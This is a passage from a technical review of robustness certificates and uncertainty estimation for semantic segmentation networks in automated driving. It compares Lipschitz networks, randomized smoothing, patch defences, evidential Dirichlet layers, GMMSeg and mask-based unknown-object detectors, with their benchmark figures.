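Most of the accuracy loss at a radius of 0.17 comes from training with noise rather than from certification. At a radius of 0.34, certified accuracy collapses on full-size images but remains high on half-size images, because shrinking an image averages away some of the noise. Shrinking also reduces a distant pedestrian from 20 by 50 pixels to 10 by 25. Abstentions tend to occur at the boundaries between classes.

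### Speed and certified accuracy

Massena and colleagues compared the two approaches on Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, counting abstentions as errors.

| Budget | Method | Certified pixel accuracy (%) | Network runs per image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 81.80 | 1 | about 0.1 |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, σ = 0.3 | 53.48 | 60 | 59.8 |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, σ = 0.2 | 83.13 | 80 | 62.1 |
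| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 77.34 | 1 | about 0.1 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, σ = 0.4 | 38.91 | 60 | 60.3 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, σ = 0.2 | 84.84 | 120 | 63.3 |

With enough noisy copies, smoothing certifies more pixels at both budgets, but it takes about 600 times as long (62 seconds rather than 0.1). A car at 50 km/h travels about 860 metres in 62 seconds. The ratio could shrink, because much of SegCertify's time goes into statistical tests rather than running the network, and Fischer and colleagues didn't optimise their code. Even so, running a large network 80 times for each video frame would be hard to do in a car.

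Smoothing also benefits from a more accurate underlying network. When Massena and colleagues applied SegCertify to their own Lipschitz network on small pet photographs, SegCertify needed more than 1,000 noisy copies to beat the network's built-in bound. LocalizedLP, a later smoothing method that accounts for which parts of the image influence each label, needs far more. According to Massena and colleagues, its developers used 153,600 noisy copies and 1,204 seconds per Cityscapes image.

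### Pedestrians and polyps

Certified pixel accuracy mainly reflects road, buildings and sky, which account for most pixels. Massena and colleagues also computed the worst possible IoU for the class "person". This IoU can fall because person pixels lose their label or because other pixels wrongly receive it, so the algorithm tries every way of dividing the perturbation budget between these two errors. The IoU is 47.4% without any perturbation, and the guaranteed value drops to 31.8% at a budget of 0.01, 11.4% at 0.05 and 3.8% at 0.1. The certificate guarantees almost nothing about people at the budget where certified pixel accuracy is 81.8%.

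Massena and colleagues got a similar result on medical images of the bowel, where they bounded the share of polyp pixels that the network could miss. The average bound was 61% at a budget of 0.1, 77% at 0.2 and 87% at 0.3. These are upper limits, which actual attacks may not reach. The bound can be much lower for individual images. In one example, the network missed 1% of the polyp, and the certificate limits the loss to 14% at a budget of 0.25. The network takes about 0.05 seconds per image, so a surgeon could in principle see the bound during the procedure, but a typical bound of 61% would be of little use.

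### How small the budget is

These budgets apply to colours on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million values. If a perturbation of length 0.1 is spread evenly over them, each one changes by

0.1 / √3,145,728 ≈ 0.000056

which is about 0.014 of one grey level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Rounding the image to whole grey levels would typically move it by a distance of about 2, or 20 times the budget. An attack that changes every value by eight levels, a common limit in tests of adversarial training, has a length of 56.

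The allowed change remains small even when it is concentrated in a small area. On a distant pedestrian of 20 by 50 pixels, a budget of 0.1 allows every colour value to change by just under half a grey level. If the whole budget is spent on one colour value of one pixel, that value can change by about 25 levels.

A network may withstand much larger changes than those it is certified against, especially random ones. But the guarantee covers only changes within the perturbation budget, and a budget of 0.1 is smaller than the difference between two photographs of the same scene taken with any real camera.

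### Certificates against patches

A printed patch changes a few pixels by a large amount, so an L2 budget of this size does not cover it. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) limits the area of the change instead of its strength. Its method, Demasked Smoothing, works with any segmentation network without retraining. It hides parts of the image, fills in the gaps with a second network and segments each reconstructed version.

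In recovery mode, the method aims to produce the right labels despite a patch. The best-performing arrangement divides the image into columns as wide as the largest expected patch. It then creates five versions of the image, each showing every fifth column and hiding the rest. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it affects at most two versions. If all five versions give a pixel the same label, an attacker can change at most two votes, and the label stays the same.

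Detection mode only has to reveal that a patch has changed a label. Each version of the image hides one vertical strip, and the strips overlap so that at least one completely covers any possible patch. The method certifies a pixel if its ordinary label matches its label in every version. If a patch changes a certified label, the version that hides the patch still produces the original label, and the disagreement triggers an alert.

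The results below are for ADE20K with BEiT-B, a transformer that reaches 53.1% mIoU without the defence. Yatsura and colleagues ran the tests on five GPUs in parallel, and the times are calculated from their totals for 2,000 images.

| Mode | Patch area (%) | Pixels certified and correct (%) | mIoU on clean images (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 63.6 | 53.1 | 3.6 |
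| Recovery | 0.5 | 46.2 | 24.9 | 2.2 |

Recovery halves the mIoU on clean images, which is unsurprising because each version shows only a fifth of the scene. Detection leaves the label map unchanged, but it falsely flags 20% of the correctly labelled pixels in clean images, too many for a car to brake for each one.

Certification is again weakest for small objects. In detection mode, the share of pixels certified per class averages 57% for classes that usually fill a large part of the image, such as road and sky, and 33% across all classes. Yatsura and colleagues point out that a patch can cover a small object entirely, so that even a human couldn't segment it. On a Cityscapes image, a patch covering 1% of the pixels is about twenty times the size of the distant pedestrian.

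The guarantee also holds only for patches up to a size chosen in advance. A poster that fills 0.5% of the image fills 2% when the car is half as far away, so a certificate for patches up to 0.5% no longer covers it.

### Verifying a trained network

Formal verification tries to prove that no permitted change to the input alters a trained network's labels. Verifiers translate the network and the permitted changes into constraints for a solver. Exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Faster verifiers overestimate the range of possible outputs, which keeps the proof valid but leaves many pixels undecided. SegFormer-B5 has 84.7 million parameters, while Massena and colleagues report that even the leading verification competitions include only simple segmentation networks with fewer than a million.

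Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, give only a statistical guarantee. In the simplest version of their method, they draw random perturbations from within the budget, run the network on each and record the largest normalised deviation of any score at any pixel. They take the second largest of 921 such values as a limit. With 99.7% confidence, at least 99% of further random perturbations keep every score's normalised deviation within that limit. The method certifies a pixel if no deviations within the limit would let another class overtake its label. Because one limit covers all the pixels at once, the method does not need to correct for millions of separate tests.

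The ranges become too wide for some networks, so Hashemi and colleagues developed a tighter version. It approximates each new output by a mixture of outputs already observed and applies the statistical limit only to the remaining error. With 8,000 samples, this took from 5.6 minutes for chest X-rays to 18.3 minutes for street scenes. The simpler version took 3.5 minutes on Cityscapes.

On Cityscapes, the simpler version left only 0.06% of pixels uncertified at a radius of 0.17, against 7% for SegCertify. At 0.82, the figures were 0.08% and 39%. But SegCertify's guarantee covers the worst perturbation within the radius, whereas the one from Hashemi and colleagues covers random perturbations drawn uniformly. Even at the larger radius, a random perturbation changes a typical colour value by less than a tenth of a grey level, which unsurprisingly rarely affects a label. An attacker would look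 for the rare perturbations that the guarantee leaves out. Hashemi and colleagues suggest an extension to worst-case distributions as future work.

Any certificate also depends on the program that computes it. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in the reference code of GloRo, a well-known method for certifying classifiers. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a handwritten-digit set as robust, although attacks within the stated budget succeeded on an even larger share. A common way of estimating a layer's constant also approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. If the estimate is 1% too low in each of 50 layers, the radius is 65% too large. Other methods approach the constant from above and avoid this error.

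### Road hazards outside the certificates

Weather changes an image far more than the budgets allow. A faint haze that brightens every value by ten grey levels moves a 1,024 by 1,024 image by about 70, or 700 times the budget of 0.1. Small camera movements also exceed the budgets. If a vertical edge 50 pixels tall, with a contrast of half the colour scale, shifts sideways by one pixel, the image moves by about 6. Night, glare and raindrops on the lens change the image far more.

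A certificate can cover some larger changes if a formula with a few parameters describes them. For example, Fischer and colleagues took a network that labels the parts of 3D objects and certified it against rotation, reaching 69% accuracy. Real fog and spray are harder to describe this way because their effect depends on the distance and shape of everything in view.

The certificate covers only slight changes to an image, so it does not show whether the network correctly labels an unknown object, such as a sofa on the road. Under domain shift, such as when a Lipschitz network trained on German streets is used on an Indian road, the network can still calculate how stable its labels are, but the certified accuracy measured on Cityscapes no longer applies.

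A hardware fault that flips a bit in a stored weight can make a layer amplify changes in its input. The network then no longer satisfies the Lipschitz bound L, so every radius calculated from L is invalid.

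## Output layers that express uncertainty

Any warning that a label is wrong has to come from the network's confidence, because a certificate doesn't show whether the label is correct. Most networks compute confidence with softmax, which can assign a label very high probability even when the object is unlike anything in the training images. Several groups have therefore replaced the usual output layer with one that also measures how much support a label has.

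### Why softmax is confident about unfamiliar objects

A hypothetical network describes each pixel by a single feature, x. Road pixels cluster around x = 0 and pavement pixels around x = 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. If both are equally common, the best softmax classifier puts the boundary at x = 2, and its logit for pavement exceeds its logit for road by 4x − 8. It gives a typical pavement pixel at x = 4 a 99.97% probability of being pavement. A sofa pixel with x = 10 is far from every training pixel, but its logits differ by 32, so the classifier gives it a probability of being pavement that is even closer to 1.

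According to *GMMSeg* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the problem arises because such a classifier learns only where the boundaries between the known classes lie. Its confidence then grows with distance from the boundary, even in directions where there were no training pixels.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, a distant pixel may cover half a kerb and half the road, and more training images would not settle its label. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as when an image contains a sofa but the training data had none. Training on pictures of sofas would reduce it. A softmax output of 50% road and 50% pavement could reflect either kind.

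### Repeated runs with dropout

The first attempts to measure epistemic uncertainty in segmentation used dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen features so that a network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Bayesian SegNet, an early encoder-decoder network, kept dropout active after training. In this procedure, called Monte Carlo dropout, the network processed each image several times with different features switched off, averaged the outputs and treated disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. According to Turacan, Reichert and colleagues (2026), in *Invascal*, Kendall and Gal later combined it with a learned estimate of the noise in the data, which covers aleatoric uncertainty.

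The drawback is that computation grows in proportion to the number of runs, so twenty runs take about twenty times as long as one unless the computer can process them in parallel. Ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, have a similar drawback. Much of the later research is therefore on estimating uncertainty from a single run.

### The Dirichlet output layer

Softmax produces one list of class probabilities per pixel. A Dirichlet layer instead produces a distribution over such lists, which can be narrow or wide. In evidential deep learning, the most common version, the layer first converts the logits into non-negative numbers called evidence, e(k), for example by replacing negative logits with zero. With K classes, the remaining steps are:

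α(k) = e(k) + 1

S = Σ α(k), summed over all classes k

p(k) = α(k) / S

u = K / S

The α(k) are the concentration parameters, S is the total strength, p(k) is the expected probability of class k, and u is the uncertainty, also called vacuity.

Cityscapes has 19 classes. With no evidence for any class, every α is 1 and S is 19, so u is 19/19, or 1, and each class has a probability of 5.3%. If the total evidence is 171, S is 190 and u is 19/190, or 0.1. If all of that evidence supports road, the probability of road is 172/190, or 91%.

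But u remains 0.1 if the 171 units are spread evenly over the 19 classes, where each class again has a probability of 5.3%. Low vacuity therefore doesn't guarantee a clear label. Turacan and colleagues make the same point with three classes: concentrations of 50, 50 and 1 give almost the same vacuity as 100, 1 and 1, although the first case is a tie. They add the entropy of the expected probabilities, which is high whenever the probabilities are spread out:

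H = −Σ p(k) · log p(k), summed over all classes k

Entropy is the same whether there is no evidence for any class or strong evidence spread evenly across the classes. Vacuity, which measures the lack of evidence, distinguishes these cases. A pixel with low vacuity and high entropy resembles the training data but is ambiguous, while high vacuity suggests an unfamiliar object.

### What training does to the evidence

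Turacan and colleagues describe three standard losses for Dirichlet layers. The simplest is the negative logarithm of the expected probability of the correct class y:

loss = log S − log α(y)

In the 19-class example, a pixel with no evidence has a loss of 2.94. The loss falls to 0.10 with 171 units of evidence for the correct class and rises to 5.25 with 171 units for a wrong class. Training therefore increases evidence where the network is usually right and limits it where the network is often wrong.

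Developers often add a second term that pulls the evidence for wrong classes towards zero. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Turacan and colleagues report that this term can substantially reduce accuracy on classes that matter for safety.

Neither term acts on unfamiliar objects, because none are labelled as such in the training images. A sofa gets little evidence only if its features do not activate the outputs for known classes such as road and car. This often happens, but the loss does not ensure it. In the one-feature example, the evidential layer is as misleading as softmax if the evidence for pavement is 4x − 8 and there is none for road. A typical pavement pixel then has 8 units of evidence and an uncertainty of 0.2, while the sofa has 32 units and an uncertainty of 0.06.

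Developers train Prior Networks, a related design, to output a flat Dirichlet distribution for unfamiliar inputs. This training requires examples of such inputs, which may not resemble those a car later encounters.

### Hammam's architecture

The most complete test of a Dirichlet layer in a driving system is in Hammam's (2026) dissertation from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Uncertainty Modelling and Out-of-Domain Identification for Object Detection in Automated Driving*. Hammam built a network for a single front-facing camera. One shared encoder feeds three decoders, which produce the semantic label map, masks of individual objects, and the distance to each object. Hammam tested a light version with a MobileNetV3 encoder and a larger one with an EfficientNet encoder.

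Between the encoder and the decoders is a variational intermediate layer. Instead of a fixed feature value, it computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, then draws the feature z at random:

z = μ + σ · ε

where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. An extra loss keeps the features close to that same distribution:

L = ½ · Σ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1), summed over all features

This loss is zero when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1, which would make the features pure noise. The decoders' losses counteract this, because reducing them requires features that carry information about the image. Training balances these losses, so small random changes to the features should not alter the output much.

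The Dirichlet layer follows the semantic decoder. Hammam trains it by maximising the Dirichlet density at a target list of probabilities y:

F = log Γ(S) − Σ log Γ(α(k)) + Σ (α(k) − 1) · log y(k)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The target gives all the probability to the true class for pixels the network labels correctly, and equal probability to every class for pixels it labels wrongly, which should raise their entropy. A final module averages entropy, strength and distance over each object's mask. The method then uses entropy to identify doubtful labels and low strength to identify unknown objects.

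This loss doesn't lower the strength of wrong predictions. With three classes, the density at the even split is 2 when every α is 1, and about 24 when every α is 10. Maximising this density therefore produces both high entropy and high strength. If strength is low on an unknown object, it is because training never raised it there.

In a small experiment, Hammam trained a softmax network and a Dirichlet network on the handwritten digits 1 to 9 and tested them on zeros as well. Both were more than 99% accurate on the digits from training. The softmax network's average certainty was 98% on correct predictions, 73% on wrong ones and 70% on zeros. As intended, the Dirichlet network's average certainty was high on correct predictions, at 92%, but only 5% on wrong ones and 4% on zeros. Its entropy barely separated zeros from ordinary mistakes, but its average strength was 145 on the familiar digits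 and 13 on zeros.

### Calibration and accuracy

For the driving tests, Hammam trained every network on Cityscapes alone. The comparison included a softmax baseline, a Prior Network and an evidential network. The table shows pixel-level results on familiar scenes, in per cent. The last column is the share of wrongly labelled pixels that the network marks as uncertain, averaged over all certainty thresholds.

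| Network | mIoU | Mean calibration error | Largest calibration error | Errors marked uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 68.7 | 1.12 | 4.53 | 18.3 |
| Softmax with variational layer | 69.9 | 0.55 | 2.89 | 35.8 |
| Prior Network | 70.9 | 0.77 | 2.91 | 27.1 |
| Evidential network | 71.4 | 0.54 | 1.48 | 43.7 |
| Hammam's Dirichlet layer | 71.3 | 0.48 | 1.45 | 58.3 |
| Dirichlet and variational layers | 72.8 | 0.23 | 1.15 | 70.2 |

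Each of the two layers helps alone, and together they reduce the mean calibration error to about a fifth of the baseline's. The improvement in the last column is more useful for a car, because the driving software has no reason to slow down when a wrong prediction has high confidence. Averaged over the thresholds, softmax assigned high confidence to more than 80% of wrong pixels, and the full design to about 30%.

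Hammam measured calibration only on familiar scenes, so we can infer little from the figures about calibration in bad weather, where the networks that de Jorge and colleagues tested were poorly calibrated. Hammam also averaged the error over confidence bins without weighting each bin by its number of pixels, so the values are not comparable with those in most other studies.

The gain in mIoU may depend on the baseline being weak. An earlier version of the work, *Identifying Out-of-Domain Objects with Dirichlet Deep Neural Networks* by Hammam, Bonarens and colleagues, gives results for both encoders. The full design raised mIoU on Cityscapes from 65.2% to 69.1% with MobileNet, but only from 72.5% to 74.1% with the stronger EfficientNet. Part of the gain may also come from the Dirichlet loss giving less weight to frequent classes such as road.

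Object masks, by contrast, improved more on unfamiliar roads. With EfficientNet, average precision rose by 0.7 points on Cityscapes, 3.8 points on the American BDD100K dataset and 4.2 points on A2D2, a collection from Audi's test cars. The relative squared error of distance estimates over 0 to 100 metres also fell, from 4.1% to 2.8%, although Hammam calculated it only for objects that the network had detected.

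Uncertainty can also filter out false detections. When Hammam discarded objects with a certainty below 60%, the precision of the MobileNet version rose from 45.1% to 57.2%, while recall fell from 39.4% to 37.5%. This is a good trade-off for a comfort function, but in emergency braking, discarding even a few detections of real pedestrians may be unacceptable.

### Finding unknown objects

Hammam tested how well networks detect unknown objects in real photographs of road hazards from Fishyscapes. None of the networks had been trained on labelled examples of such objects. In the table, AUROC is the probability that a random unknown object is scored as more likely to be unknown than a random known one. All figures are percentages.

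| Encoder | Method | Unknown objects found | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | Softmax | 15.3 | 83.4 | 52.2 |
| MobileNet | Evidential | 28.2 | 93.4 | 30.1 |
| MobileNet | Hammam's full design | 30.4 | 94.5 | 16.3 |
| EfficientNet | Softmax | 17.1 | 84.7 | 49.7 |
| EfficientNet | Evidential | 32.1 | 94.9 | 25.3 |
| EfficientNet | Hammam's full design | 35.8 | 96.7 | 10.2 |

The full design has by far the lowest false positive rate with both encoders. A separate comparison supports using both strength and entropy, because strength was better at separating unknown objects from known ones, while entropy was better at separating correct labels from incorrect ones.

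The first column of figures is much less reassuring, since even the best version found only about a third of the unknown objects. The other two measures appear to describe how well the network sorts objects that already have masks. The decoder that draws the masks has learned only from known classes, and if it draws no mask around a fallen box, the last module has nothing to average. The per-pixel strength map might still reveal the box, but the dissertation reports detection results for whole objects.

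Choosing the threshold is another practical problem. In the earlier paper, Hammam and colleagues set it by hand at 60% after experiments on how best to separate known from unknown objects. A carmaker can do the same with a test set, but it can't check the threshold against objects it hasn't thought of.

### The claim of no added inference cost

Hammam defines real-time operation as adding no computation at inference, and claims the design meets this standard. The claim is plausible for the Dirichlet layer, since summing 19 numbers and computing an entropy takes almost no time compared with running an encoder.

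The variational layer is harder to reconcile with the claim. According to the dissertation, the network draws several random versions of the features during use, passes them through the decoders and combines the outputs. The encoder runs only once, so this takes less computation than Monte Carlo dropout across the whole network. But with ten samples, the decoders would still run ten times. Hammam reports no running times, and the dissertation's conclusion makes the weaker claim that the added computation is not significant. Until someone measures the running time, developers should assume that the repeated decoder runs add to it.

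### Wasserstein losses for evidential networks

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (October 2026), Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues keep the standard evidential layer but change the loss. They argue that the common squared-error loss pushes predictions too strongly towards full certainty. They instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Because they treat all classes as equally far apart, the basic version of the loss reduces to 1 − p(y), where p(y) is the expected probability of the correct class.

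They also tested second- and third-order versions, which they expected to emphasise large errors. That expectation doesn't follow from their definition. If every move costs either 0 or 1, raising the cost to a power changes nothing, and only the final root remains:

W(q) = (1 − p(y))^(1/q)

When p(y) is 0.99, this gives 0.01 for the first order, 0.1 for the second and 0.22 for the third, so higher orders give small errors more weight. The order is therefore best treated as another setting to tune.

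Brosch and colleagues trained DeepLabv3+ and SegFormer on Cityscapes and chose DeepLabv3+ with the second-order loss for their main comparison. Each cell below gives the average precision, then the FPR95, both in per cent. The Mahalanobis score measures how far a pixel's features are from those typical of the known classes.

| Score | LostAndFound | RoadObstacle21 | Fishyscapes | RoadAnomaly21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
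| Monte Carlo dropout | 36.8 / 35.6 | 4.9 / 50.3 | 14.4 / 47.8 | 28.9 / 69.5 |
| Maximum softmax | 30.1 / 33.2 | 15.7 / 16.6 | 5.6 / 40.5 | 28.0 / 72.1 |
| Softmax entropy | 47.1 / 21.6 | 28.4 / 26.7 | 15.8 / 36.1 | 30.0 / 73.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.0 / 12.9 | 20.9 / 13.1 | 32.9 / 8.7 | 20.0 / 87.0 |
| Wasserstein evidential | 62.9 / 49.0 | 7.1 / 53.9 | 18.0 / 44.3 | 57.9 / 51.7 |

The evidential score is clearly the best of these on RoadAnomaly21, which contains animals, unusual vehicles and other rare objects. On the other three benchmarks, it produces more false alarms at 95% recall than the entropy of an ordinary softmax output. In Brosch and colleagues' comparison on RoadObstacle21, its average precision is less than half that of the maximum softmax probability, although they describe their gains on that benchmark as particularly clear.

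Monte Carlo dropout does no better. Its average precision is below that of softmax entropy on all four benchmarks, despite the repeated runs.

The second-order loss made DeepLabv3+ much less accurate on known classes. Its mIoU on Cityscapes fell from 80.1% with ordinary training to between 51.1% and 62.7%, depending on the weights of the other loss terms. A car using this model would get better warnings about strange objects but would label ordinary ones much less accurately. SegFormer lost less accuracy, falling from 84.0% to about 80.6% whichever order Brosch and colleagues used. It also reached the highest average precision on RoadAnomaly21, 64.5%, with the third-order loss, although this is the best of many settings tried on that benchmark.

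Hammam's evidential baseline was more accurate than its softmax counterpart, while these networks lost accuracy. However, Hammam's softmax network was much weaker to begin with, scoring only 68.7%. An evidential training loss may help a weak network but hold back a strong one, so claims that evidential layers preserve accuracy need testing on well-trained networks.

### Does low evidence indicate ignorance?

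The size of S, the sum of the concentration parameters, depends on how long training lasts and which loss terms limit the evidence, as well as on what the data contain. It is therefore not a count of relevant observations, even though the word "evidence" suggests one. In a simple statistical model, the concentration parameters are such counts. After seeing 100 road pixels, one adds 100 to the parameter for road. A neural network is instead trained to reduce a loss. Under the loss log S − log α(y), a pixel with 171 units of evidence for the correct class has a loss of 0.10, and one with 1,710 units has a loss of 0.01. Training can always reduce this loss by adding more evidence, even if it uses the same few images repeatedly.

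Brosch and colleagues trained a second-order DeepLabv3+ network with a loss that includes a Dice term, which rewards overlap between predicted and true regions and has nothing to do with unknown objects. When they raised the term's weight from 0.75 to 0.80, average precision fell from 62.9% to 27.4% on LostAndFound but rose from 7.1% to 18.7% on RoadObstacle21. The training images were the same, so differences in the network's exposure to sofas and boxes can't explain these changes. Random differences between training runs may explain part of them, but that would be no more reassuring.

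The KL term, which is supposed to prevent unsupported evidence, didn't stabilise the score. Average precision on LostAndFound ranged from 6.4% to 36.5% across three weights for this term, although the weight of the squared-error term also changed slightly.

With the standard conversion from logits to evidence, SegFormer's uncertainty reflected the scale of its logits and had little to do with how familiar the pixels were. Its logits mostly ranged from −30 to 5, whereas those of DeepLabv3+ ranged from about −550 to 1,500. For around 12% of pixels, all of SegFormer's logits were negative, so the conversion gave these pixels zero evidence and maximum uncertainty even when the label was valid. Brosch and colleagues fixed this with softplus, a smooth function that turns every logit into a positive number.

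A score can be useful without measuring ignorance in any strict sense. If strength separates road hazards from cars on real photographs, as it does in Hammam's tests, an engineer can set a threshold and use it. The score is then an empirical detector, so the engineer has to test it again after any change to the loss, the encoder or the training schedule, and good results on boxes don't guarantee good results on animals.

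Turacan and colleagues respond by training the strength separately. Their network, which labels laser scanner measurements instead of camera images, has one output for class probabilities π(k) and another for a single strength value s. The evidence for each class is s · π(k). With three classes and π of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, a strength of 1 gives final probabilities of 0.48, 0.27 and 0.25, while a strength of 30 gives 0.85, 0.11 and 0.04. Adjusting the strength can't change the label, because it scales the evidence for every class by the same factor.

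Training fits the evidence weight s / (K + s) to the probability that the first output assigned to the correct class. A cap on this target stops the strength from growing without limit. Turacan and colleagues report better calibration than ordinary training and competitive accuracy, with little extra computation.

This makes the strength much less arbitrary, because its target is now how well the network labels the training data. But the strength output learns to predict mistakes on familiar kinds of objects, so its value for an unfamiliar kind is still an extrapolation.

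### Modelling the features of each class

A different approach is to ask how common a pixel's features were in training. GMMSeg, the method of Liang and colleagues, replaces the softmax classifier with a model of the feature density of each class:

p(x | c) = Σ π(c,m) · N(x; μ(c,m), Σ(c,m)), summed over the components m

N is a Gaussian distribution with mean μ(c,m) and covariance Σ(c,m), and π(c,m) is its weight. Each class has several Gaussians, since road can be dry, wet or in shadow, and a single average would describe none of these well. To label a pixel, GMMSeg compares the densities using Bayes' rule:

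p(c | x) = p(x | c) / Σ p(x | k), summed over all classes k

This version of the rule treats all classes as equally likely in advance.

In the one-feature example, the density of pavement is 0.40 at x = 4 and about 66 million times lower at x = 10, where the sofa is. Bayes' rule still gives the sofa a probability of almost 1 for pavement, because the density of road is even lower there. The label is still wrong, but the network now also has the density, which shows how unusual the pixel is.

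GMMSeg alternates between two training tasks. In one, the expectation-maximisation algorithm assigns each class's training pixels to that class's Gaussians, then adjusts the Gaussians to fit them. In the other, ordinary training with the cross-entropy loss improves the features. Earlier methods usually fitted Gaussians to the features of a network that was already trained. GMMSeg learns the features and the Gaussians together, so the density model is built into the network.

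Unlike the Wasserstein loss, GMMSeg didn't reduce accuracy. Liang and colleagues tested it with DeepLabv3+, SegFormer and two other architectures, and report mIoU gains of 0.5 to 0.8 points on Cityscapes and 0.6 to 1.5 points on ADE20K. They also report that the Cityscapes network, without training on foreign objects, detected unknown objects better than methods designed for softmax networks on Fishyscapes and an earlier collection of road anomalies. That 2022 comparison predates most methods that reject whole masks.

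A density model works only if unfamiliar objects produce unfamiliar features. Training the features to separate known classes does not require the encoder to preserve other differences. If it discards whatever distinguishes a grey sofa from grey road, both get the same features and therefore the same density. SNGP and deep deterministic uncertainty are designed to prevent this collapse. Both combine residual connections with limits on how far each layer can stretch its input, so that different inputs keep different features. SNGP then uses an output layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, while deep deterministic uncertainty fits a Gaussian to each class.

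In the Wasserstein study, Mahalanobis distance has the lowest FPR95 of the five scores in the table on three benchmarks, including 8.7% on Fishyscapes. On RoadAnomaly21, however, it falsely flags 87% of ordinary pixels. The photographs in that collection differ from Cityscapes in much more than the anomalous object, so the features of ordinary road and trees have probably moved away from their usual values too. A sofa on a familiar street and snow on a familiar road both increase the distance from the training data, so driving software can't use that distance alone to decide whether to brake for an obstacle or slow down for the weather.

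## Mask-based decoders and unknown objects

Evidential layers and density models score each pixel separately, which tends to produce speckled maps with false alarms along the outlines of ordinary objects. Mask2Former instead proposes whole regions and gives each one a class, so a pixel can lie outside every region that the network recognises. In 2022 and 2023, four research groups used this property to look for unknown objects.

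### From queries to pixel labels

Mask2Former consists of an encoder, a pixel decoder that restores a detailed feature grid, and a transformer decoder. The transformer decoder uses a fixed set of learned vectors called queries, typically 100, and several layers of attention update each query with features from the image. Each query n then produces a mask and a list of class probabilities. The mask value m(n,x), between 0 and 1, indicates how strongly pixel x belongs to the query's region. The probabilities p(n,c) cover the known classes and one extra option, "no object".

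Training first matches each labelled region to the query that fits it best. The loss then trains each matched query to predict its region's mask and class, and the other queries to predict "no object". In Cityscapes, each of the 19 classes forms at most one region per image, so a model with 100 queries leaves at least 81 unmatched.

Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, give the rule that turns regions into pixel scores:

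s(c,x) = Σ p(n,c) · m(n,x), summed over the queries n

The label map records the known class with the highest score.

Suppose three queries, for road, pavement and person, each give their own class a probability of 0.95 and "no object" 0.05. At an ordinary road pixel, the mask values are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, so the class scores are about 0.93, 0.01 and 0.01. At a pixel on a fallen sofa, the mask values are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, so the scores are about 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, which are low for every known class.

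Softmax over the known classes cannot show that the sofa matches none of them. If the sofa's scores had to sum to one, they would become 57% road, 29% pavement and 14% person, which looks like ordinary doubt between familiar classes. Even without this normalisation, the label map records the sofa as road, because road has the highest score, 0.04. A warning requires a further step that checks the scores themselves.

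As with low Dirichlet strength, nothing in ordinary training ensures that the masks are low on a sofa.

### RbA

RbA, short for "rejected by all", adds up the scores of all K known classes and reverses the sign:

RbA(x) = −Σ tanh(s(c,x)), summed over the known classes c

The function tanh keeps each positive score between 0 and 1. A value near zero indicates an unknown object. The sum matters most at the border between two known regions, where both classes have moderate scores:

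| Pixel | Road | Pavement | Person | 1 − highest score | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | −0.75 |
| Edge of the pavement | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.43 | −0.89 |
| Sofa | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.96 | −0.07 |

A score based on the highest class alone rates the edge of the pavement as fairly suspicious, while RbA does not.

The method assumes that each query detects one class. To test this, Nayal and colleagues switched off all queries except the one specialised in a given class. Accuracy on Cityscapes barely changed for most classes but fell for rare ones such as train, truck and bus, whose queries evidently depend on the others.

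On the real road hazards of Fishyscapes, scoring the same trained network's outputs with RbA instead of the largest class score mainly reduced false alarms. FPR95 fell from 22.1% to 10.6%, while average precision rose only slightly, from 58.5% to 61.0%.

The encoder had a larger effect. With ResNet-101 instead of the transformer Swin-B, average precision on the same photographs was 30.1% and FPR95 was 26.3%. A per-pixel DeepLabv3+, scored with a standardised version of its largest logit, did better than the ResNet-101 model on both measures (36.6% and 14.5%), so a mask decoder does not guarantee better detection.

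The best evidence that the decoder itself helps detect unknown objects comes from the BRAVO challenge, where Mask2Former's decoder detected them better than a linear layer on the same DINOv2 encoder.

### Maskomaly and EAM

*Maskomaly* (Ackermann and Sakaridis, 2023) also leaves the network unchanged. It combines two scores, weighted 0.6 and 0.4. The first is high where no mask of a known class covers the pixel, and a correction lowers it where known regions meet. The second uses queries whose masks tend to land on unknown objects and are discarded from the ordinary label map.

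Ackermann and Sakaridis choose the useful queries by measuring how well each mask overlaps labelled anomalies in validation images from SegmentMeIfYouCan. The detector therefore relies on examples of anomalies, although the network's weights never change and they describe the method as zero-shot because it needs no training on anomalies.

They also measure how sensitive each method is to the choice of threshold, which average precision does not reflect, by finding the widest range of thresholds over which the F1 score stays above 60%. On an older collection of road anomalies, that range covers 67% of the scale for Maskomaly and 25% for Maximized Entropy, a per-pixel method trained on foreign objects. Maximized Entropy has the higher average precision there, 79.7% against 70.9%, but its threshold would be harder to set.

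Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić introduced EAM in 2023. It derives its score from uncertainty about whole masks and can also be trained on images of foreign objects.

### Training on borrowed objects

For outlier exposure, developers usually cut objects out of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and paste them into Cityscapes scenes. Further training then lowers the scores of known classes on the pasted pixels. Nayal and colleagues use this loss:

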